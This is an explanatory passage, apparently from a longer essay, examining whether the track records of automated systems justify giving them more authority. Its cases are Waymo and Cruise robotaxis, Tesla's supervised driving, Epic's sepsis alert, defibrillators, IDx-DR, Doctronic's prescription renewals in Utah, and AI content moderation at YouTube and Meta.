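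Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software repair. Freeway rides returned in late July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 a day later. From 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been offering them in five areas.

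Waymo answered that the incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. Many trains presumably also crossed the faulty track circuit in Washington without a collision or injury. A car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone adds a few safe miles to its record, even if it might have killed a worker standing in a different place.

The DMV's order was well aimed because it did not restrict Waymo's service on surface streets, where the company provides more than half a million trips a week and has the record to justify it. The order also requires Waymo to show, before the cars return, that they detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, rather than requiring a set number of miles. The July return shows how hard that evidence is to judge, since the repair clearly didn't cover every kind of closure.

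### School buses

A permit to operate on a street applies to every situation that arises there, including those nobody thought to list. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. Waymo had opened its service there in June, during the school holidays, so its first weeks of public rides would have included few encounters with school buses.

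Waymo said its car was leaving a driveway partly blocked by the bus and could not see the lights or the stop arm from there. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases since the start of its school year. In some of them, the car slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software.

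Austin's school district continued to report violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to limit its operating hours by keeping its cars off the road while school buses were running, but the company declined. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation. The Board found that in one case that month, a car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

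When Waymo announced the recall, it cited its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians. The rate is accurate, and the pedestrian record is among the strongest parts of the comparison, but it gives little information about how the cars behave around stopped school buses, an uncommon situation in which a mistake could kill a child. The better measure is how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally. California has since made such violations easier to count. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), from July 2026 a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send the company a notice, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

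### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and stayed there, blocking traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. That day, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and the cars waited in the road.

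In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, each car requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the requests keep about eight assistants busy. If a power cut makes every car request help ten times an hour, the company suddenly needs more than 80. With only eight on duty, the queue grows while the power is out.

Years of encountering isolated dark traffic lights would not have revealed the problem, because each car would have received a prompt answer. The cars' failures were also far from independent, since one power cut affected all of them and they all relied on the same group of people for answers. A thousand human drivers would have handled the dark lights with varying skill, but they wouldn't all have had to wait for help from the same people.

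Waymo said it would improve its emergency procedures and give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Giving the cars this information removes some of the requests, but also removes a human check at some of the intersections where the cars' software had been uncertain. The CPUC said it was looking into the incident.

The rules that California adopted in April 2026 address several of the same dangers, although the state began drafting them before the power cut. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an official order. They must also report stuck vehicles. Waymo's crash comparison would include a collision with a stalled car, but not the delay if a stalled car held up a fire engine.

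### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars obstructing its crews. A week after the vote a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

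On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect the person underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but here it made her injuries worse. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

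The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown it video of the impact but not of the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had planned to play the video rather than describe the dragging, that a poor internet connection sometimes kept officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody had then told them about the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis the next month.

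The dragging on its own was a rare error with a specific cause. Engineers can repair faulty software and test the result, so a regulator could have responded as the DMV later did to Waymo, by restricting the cars until the company had fixed the problem. The failure to disclose the dragging did wider damage because regulators depend on the company for most of what they know about its cars. One concealed failure casts doubt on the rest of the record, including the miles without incident. Driving more miles cannot restore a regulator's confidence when the company may be choosing what to report.

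### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has a far larger record than Waymo, but it comes from customers who watch the road and stay ready to take over while a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and navigates. In late 2025 Tesla reported about one major collision for every five million miles with the system engaged, compared with one for every 700,000 miles for American drivers in general. It counts a collision against the system even if the driver switched the system off up to five seconds before impact. The company has long argued that billions of such miles, on every sort of road, will teach its software to handle situations too rare for a small test fleet to encounter. In June 2025 it began a taxi service in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one.

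This broad experience helps Tesla find faults, and Waymo has nothing comparable in small towns. But the collision figures are weak evidence that the cars can drive safely without supervision, because drivers prevent some of the system's crashes. Suppose that every collision began with a software error and that drivers caught 90% of such errors before impact. Without drivers, the cars would have had a major collision every 500,000 miles, somewhat more often than the average American driver does. If drivers caught 99%, the cars would have had one every 50,000 miles. Tesla could narrow this range by publishing how often drivers intervene and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

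The national average is also too generous a baseline, because it includes many old cars without automatic braking, while Teslas are mostly recent and well equipped. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and may prefer to drive themselves in bad conditions. A fairer comparison would match Teslas using the system with Teslas driven by hand on the same roads in the same weather.

Miles driven with nobody ready to intervene are the most direct evidence about an unsupervised taxi service, and Tesla had hardly any when it began removing its employees from the cars. Starting small in one city is a reasonable way to collect them. Before using that record to justify expanding the service, Tesla would need to publish its driverless mileage alongside its crashes, as Waymo does.

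## What counts as success: medical alerts and decisions

The same medical system can look very good or nearly useless depending on how success is defined. Medical failures are often less obvious than car crashes, which are usually easy to recognise even when companies and regulators argue about which ones to count. A warning may be correct but useless because the doctors are already treating the patient, and two doctors may disagree about whether a prescription was safe to renew.

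### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's records every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. It only gives advice, but each alert takes time from nurses and doctors who have other patients.

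Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model in 2021, when a Michigan team published an independent test covering 38,455 hospitalisations. The model had raised an alert in 18% of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who really had sepsis, was 12%. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, this works out as follows:

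| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model raised no alert for two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It still classified 797 of every 1,000 patients correctly, because when a condition is uncommon, overall accuracy mostly measures how often a system doesn't raise an alert. A model that never raised one would have been correct for 934.

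Even the count of 22 correct alerts overstates how much the model helped. In the Michigan data, only about five of those alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, and doctors were already treating the others.

False alarms also make correct alerts less useful. Staff who find nothing wrong with seven out of eight flagged patients may start to dismiss alerts without looking, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases.

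### What Epic had counted

Epic disputed the findings, and much of the disagreement concerns the definition of sepsis. Epic's information sheet listed an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 76–83% for the model, while the Michigan team found 63%. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

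Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but thought billing codes were too imprecise because hospitals and departments bill differently.

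The timing is probably the more serious problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that raises its score in response may predict very well which patients the hospital will bill for sepsis without the doctor learning anything new. Epic's measure was reasonable for predicting what hospitals would eventually record, but a hospital that wanted to treat patients sooner needed to know how often the model flagged sepsis before its staff recognized it.

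### The pandemic and the second version

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that alerts increased elsewhere too. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

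This does not show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the study did not check how many alerts were correct. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward, and hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis. The number of alerts was the first sign that the pandemic had changed the model's operating domain within weeks.

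Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
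| AUC | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but even at the site with the fewest false alarms, 74% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

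The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there drops to about 42%. Excluding them is fair in a test of forecasting, since a patient who arrives with sepsis needs no forecast, but a hospital would be wrong to expect the model to catch most sepsis cases.

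The new version's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it at nine hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Across the same 198,494 visits, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC from 85% to 94%, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used. Under the definition most common in research, the AUC fell from 89% to 75% when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood test that often indicates suspected sepsis. Part of the model's apparent accuracy therefore still comes from what doctors have already noticed.

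The silent test took place before the hospitals considered using the alerts, which is the right order but apparently an uncommon one. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems often introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

A hospital that adopts a model without checking it adds to the number of users without adding any evidence that the model works. Other hospitals could still take this model's popularity as evidence, since hundreds had chosen it and it came from a supplier they already used. If each adoption reassures the next hospital, use can keep growing without new evidence. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the first version outside Epic produced AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. Good results at one hospital were therefore weak evidence about the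 next. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

Better predictions also don't necessarily save lives. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether patients did better with the alerts than without them.

### Defibrillators for bystanders

An automated external defibrillator has more authority than a sepsis alert because it decides whether a patient may receive an electric shock. It analyzes the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest, mainly to detect ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping blood. On most models a person presses a button to deliver the shock, but only after the machine has approved it. A bystander who can't read a heart rhythm has no way to check the machine's decision.

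Medical staff once made this judgement themselves. As machines took it over, use spread from hospitals and ambulance crews to police officers, security guards and eventually the public. In 1997 a task force of the American Heart Association set performance goals for machines meant for public use. It gave a separate goal for each type of rhythm, including these:

| Rhythm | Right decision | Accuracy required | Minimum number of test recordings |
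|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | over 90% | 200 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | over 75% | 50 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | over 99% | 100 |
| No electrical activity | No shock | over 95% | 100 |

The task force was stricter about unnecessary shocks than about missed ones. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, as it does for sepsis. The required tests were small, since 100 normal recordings without an error rule out only error rates above about 3%. Small tests are more acceptable here because rescuers are told to use the machine only on someone who has collapsed and isn't breathing normally, and few such people have a normal heart rhythm. Most people whose hearts have stopped will die without treatment, so trying the machine risks unusually little.

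These goals concern only the machine's reading of the heart. The Public Access Defibrillation Trial, which reported its results in 2004, tested whether volunteers could find the machine, attach the pads and save somebody. It recruited about 19,000 volunteers in 993 places such as shopping centres and apartment complexes. The researchers randomly chose which places would train volunteers only in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and which would also give them defibrillators. Of the 107 people whose hearts stopped at the CPR-only places, 15 survived, compared with 30 of 128 at the places with defibrillators.

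Survival is a much better measure of success than the machine's accuracy, because it reflects every delay and mistake by the people using it. The result was still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from 7% more survivors to nearly four times as many. It also applied to trained volunteers in organised groups, and only two of the survivors were in residential complexes. A trial published in 2008 gave home defibrillators to the families of about half of its 7,000 heart patients and found almost no difference in deaths. The machines could read a heart rhythm as well at home as in public places, but many patients' hearts stopped when nobody was there to see it.

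### A trial of the exact task

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs for this damage and decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without needing one to review the images.

The program had no record of working alone in ordinary clinics. Its maker instead ran a trial designed to match the proposed use closely, which Abràmoff and colleagues described in 2018. It worked like this:

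1. The company froze the software, so that the version in the trial would be the version it sold.
2. Ten primary care practices recruited 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye damage.
3. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The program then recommended a referral or another test in a year, or reported that the images weren't good enough.
4. Professional photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and experts at a separate centre graded them without seeing the program's answers.
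5. The researchers compared the results with targets fixed in advance: a sensitivity of at least 85% and a *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, of at least 82.5%.

The program had 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and it produced a result for 96% of patients. Of the 819 patients in the main analysis, 198 had more than mild damage, and the program missed 25 of them. Because there were so few cases, its true sensitivity could have been as low as 82%.

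About 73% of the patients the program flagged had the disease, compared with 12% for the sepsis alert at Michigan. Part of the difference arises because nearly a quarter of the patients in the trial had the disease, and a flag is more likely to be correct when the disease is common. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where one in ten has the disease, the same program would flag 87 of the 100 who have it and about 84 of the 900 who don't, so about half its flags would be correct. A company or clinic that quotes the share of flags that were correct should also give the share of patients who had the disease.

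This is among the strongest arguments for new authority in any of the cases so far. The trial used the same software in the same kind of clinic, with the same kind of staff and no specialist to catch errors, so nearly all the conditions that usually change when a system's authority expands stayed the same. The worst harm was also limited. A false alarm sends a patient to a specialist unnecessarily, and many of the patients the program misses will be tested again a year later, though some may lose sight in the meantime. The FDA authorised the program only for this disease, in adults not already diagnosed with it.

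### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic could renew prescriptions. A state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive certain rules while it tests a new technology. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a national database of prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health, and approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and can extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled substances.

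Doctors have to review the first renewals before the system can act alone. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reported that this meant the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The contract is less demanding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, applies the number to all drugs together:

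| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

250 renewals without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.2%. Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year. At an error rate just under that bound, 20,000 renewals would include almost 240 mistakes, most of them probably harmless.

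The difference between the two versions of the rule matters most for the riskier drugs. If each category needed 250 correct renewals, the 1.2% bound would apply to blood thinners on their own. Under the contract, if the 250 patients were spread evenly over the 190 drugs, about five would take one of the four blood thinners on the list, and five correct renewals rule out only error rates above 45%.

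The contract doesn't require the 250 renewals to be correct, either. Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the system, but the contract sets no minimum rate of agreement. The state later wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves the decision to officials' judgement. A threshold fixed in advance, like the ones for IDx-DR, would have made it harder for officials to accept whatever result they got.

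### Where the 99% came from

Nolan also reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's scientists got this figure from a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. According to the company's proposal to the state, the system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of these cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in 81%.

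The study's urgent care patients had new complaints that needed treatment. Someone renewing a blood pressure drug already has a treatment, and the system has to find out whether anything has changed that makes it unsafe. The study therefore gave little evidence about renewals, just as Ariane 4's flights gave little evidence about Ariane 5's path. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, who thought Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

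That criticism is only partly fair, because phase one collects the missing data at little risk while a doctor approves every renewal. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects more broadly that companies are setting their own benchmarks and promising to study performance later. Bressman would prefer something like a medical licence, with common national standards that AI systems must meet before they practise. This objection is stronger, because the contract has benchmarks but no pass marks.

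The FDA has not intervened so far. It told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic regards its service as medical practice, which the states regulate. Bressman interprets the FDA's guidance to mean that the system is a medical device. If the agency had treated it as one, as it did IDx-DR, Doctronic might have had to run a trial of renewals first.

### The state and the medical board

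On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had heard about it only after it started. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. They also argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

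The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the programme already met the normal standard of care. This is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's main worry, which was what would happen once doctors no longer approved each renewal.

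The state made a fuller case in May in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the system with how people actually get renewals. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records. About one in five adults in Utah has no regular primary care provider, and people who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

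Ordinary practice is the right baseline, and the board's letter describes something closer to ideal practice. But nobody in this dispute has measured how often ordinary renewals are wrong, so there is no error rate to compare the system's against. According to the memorandum, the system has access to which drugs a patient has collected, but usually not to their laboratory results, hospital visits or new diagnoses. This information matters most for long-term illnesses, which are what the programme covers.

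The office decided against making access to health records compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and ask for a reason if they decline both. It also proposed stricter rules for some drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- Patients on certain blood thinners should answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer should send the case to a doctor.
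- These patients should also have recent laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days.

These changes put human checks where a mistake could do the most harm, which seems better than suspending the whole programme or treating all 190 drugs alike. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

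### The first results

In May, the state published data from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

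Both numbers are well below 99.2%, though they measure something different. A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed anyone. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, described the disagreements as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk", and the office had received no reports of serious incidents. But if 8 out of 250 renewals failed to satisfy either doctor, the true failure rate could be almost 6%, about five times the upper bound for a clean record.

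Doctronic's 97% figure is also generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The second doctors usually overruled the first, which shows that doctors often disagree about these cases. Some of them would presumably have questioned renewals that the first doctor approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, notes that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. A proper test of that would require a second doctor to also review a random sample of the approved renewals, without knowing the first doctor's answer. Including renewals by human doctors would supply the missing baseline, which is how often doctors agree with each other.

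Agreement is also a limited measure because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new ulcer, the doctor reading its notes could easily miss it too. Later harm to patients would be a better measure, but the contract requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who bleeds two months later may go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic.

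The system passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and in 31% of those cases the doctors thought it had been too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, which could raise approvals from 72% to about 81% of requests. This would save doctors time, but the extra approvals would be in cases that the present version refers to doctors, so its record includes no approvals like them. Doctors should review these new approvals from the start, as they did for the first 250 patients.

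Seven months after the launch, the programme was still in phase one. The state had commissioned an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the medical board. Doctronic told Perrone in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and its founders hope eventually to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. The system would have to diagnose patients to write new prescriptions, so a record of renewals would provide very little evidence of how well it would do. In the urgent-care study, which is closer to that task, the system's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in almost one case in five.

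## Average accuracy and who bears the errors: content moderation

Doctors in Utah could read each of the first 250 prescription renewals. Nobody can check a social network's decisions that way, because Facebook alone removes millions of posts and accounts a day, mostly without a person looking at them. Companies instead judge their moderation systems by average accuracy and by what happens when users appeal. A system can do well on both measures and still treat one group of users much worse than the rest.

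### From matching copies to applying rules

Platforms automate moderation in several ways that need very different abilities. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, describes all but the last of these:

- *Matching copies.* A person decides that an image is illegal, such as a photograph of child abuse. The platform stores a digital fingerprint of it, compares new uploads with the stored fingerprints, and usually removes identical or nearly identical copies.
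- *Flagging for review.* A classifier, which is a program trained on posts that people have already labelled, estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. A person then looks at the most serious, most likely or fastest-spreading cases and decides.
- *Removing alone.* A classifier removes the post itself when its estimate is high enough.
- *Applying written rules.* A large language model receives the platform's policy and the post, and decides whether the post breaks the policy.

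Matching can be extremely accurate because a person has already made the difficult decision, and the system only has to recognise the same picture again. Years of success at matching are therefore almost no evidence that a language model can tell a threat from a joke between friends. One wrong entry in the store can also make the system remove every copy of a harmless picture. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions independently, complained that the company did not measure the accuracy of its matching separately for each policy, The Verge Today reported.

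A good record at flagging is also weak evidence for letting the same classifier remove posts without review. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, and reviewers remove 600 and clear 400. The classifier has saved the reviewers a great deal of searching, but if the platform lets it remove everything it flags, 400 people lose harmless posts.

Overall figures combine different moderation tasks. In the EU in the first half of 2025, automated systems carried out 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts. The share was 99% for spam but 11% for violence and incitement. Spam made up more than half of the automated removals, so a company that cited its automation's overall accuracy to justify letting it judge threats would be relying mostly on evidence about spam.

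Before Meta lets a new tool act, it gives the tool a "shadow" period like the one Zhao and colleagues recommend, and has people check the tool's results on current posts.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home. Until then, the company had mostly used classifiers to flag videos and people to decide whether to remove them, and every quarter the reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let its systems remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check.

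The first two columns below come from YouTube's counts, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The last column comes from Google (2022), YouTube's parent company. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
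| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |

YouTube's removals rose by 87%. The share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, which is fairly strong evidence that the decisions had become less accurate. YouTube had expected this, and it deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Those removals included videos of harmless dares that the systems misclassified as dangerous to children.

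The company also tried to limit the damage from each mistake. It assigned more staff to appeals, and when a video was removed without human review, it issued a "strike" (a formal penalty against the channel) only if it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

Facebook also lost reviewers, but it accepted missed violations rather than wrongful removals. According to Tubefilter, its removals of child sexual abuse material fell by almost half that quarter, and its removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%. This presumably left more harmful material visible to users, whereas YouTube's mistakes took down creators' videos. An error rate that combines both kinds of mistake would not show who was harmed by the change.

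In September YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" (Tubefilter, 2020). Accuracy was probably not the only reason, since it had also become easier for reviewers to return to work. By late 2022 only 11% of appeals succeeded, less than half the share before the pandemic, though the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to the returning reviewers and how much to better classifiers.

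YouTube expanded its systems' authority in response to a crisis and never claimed that their track record justified it. Reviewers had been overruling millions of the systems' flags, which was a reason against the expansion. It still seems defensible as a temporary measure, because YouTube knew which mistakes it was accepting, could reverse most of them, and took back some of the authority once it had an alternative.

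### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a more permanent change on 19 March 2026. Over the next few years, it would move moderation to more advanced AI systems and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models.

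Meta (2026) promised to deploy each AI system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against the loss of an account and on reports to the police.

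The change seems to have gone faster than the announcement suggested. In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the 90% as a share of employees rather than of review requests. Staff numbers have fallen by much less, with Meta's moderation workforce for the EU going from about 7,700 in March to 5,900 by August, according to Shopifreaks (2026).

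Sources within the company told the *Financial Times* that the main purpose was to help fund Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and pointed to its tests, in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Both motives could be real. Meta did set a condition in advance, which YouTube did not have time to do. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that Meta compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and requires the model to meet specific accuracy benchmarks. But it doesn't give the benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are or whether a model has ever failed one.

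The 13% figure is also hard to interpret. It is relative to the reviewers' mistakes, so if they get ten decisions in 100 wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong. Meta has not broken it down by language, policy or type of mistake. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so it is unclear how much of the figure applies to the model now in use. Results for one model are weak evidence about another, even if both receive the same written policy.

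heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A model can learn the reviewers' mistakes this way, and if similar reviewers then grade the test, they may mark those mistakes as correct.

Several Meta employees described the results less favourably, telling the *Guardian* in November that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes an employee who found it much harder than before to reach anyone able to correct a mistake. Some teams had lost at least half their staff.

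A few anonymous employees, whose colleagues have just lost their jobs, can't establish an error rate. Neither can a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, but the increase could partly reflect more people reporting cases to the group. Still, Meta's figure and the employees' complaint about other languages can both be true.

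### A better average and a worse result for some

Suppose a platform makes a million moderation decisions, of which 100,000 concern posts in one smaller language. Human reviewers get 5% wrong in every language. A new model does better than they do in the larger languages and worse in the smaller one:

| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger languages | 900,000 | 45,000 (5%) | 36,000 (4%) |
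| Smaller language | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 7,500 (7.5%) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 43,500 (4.35%) |

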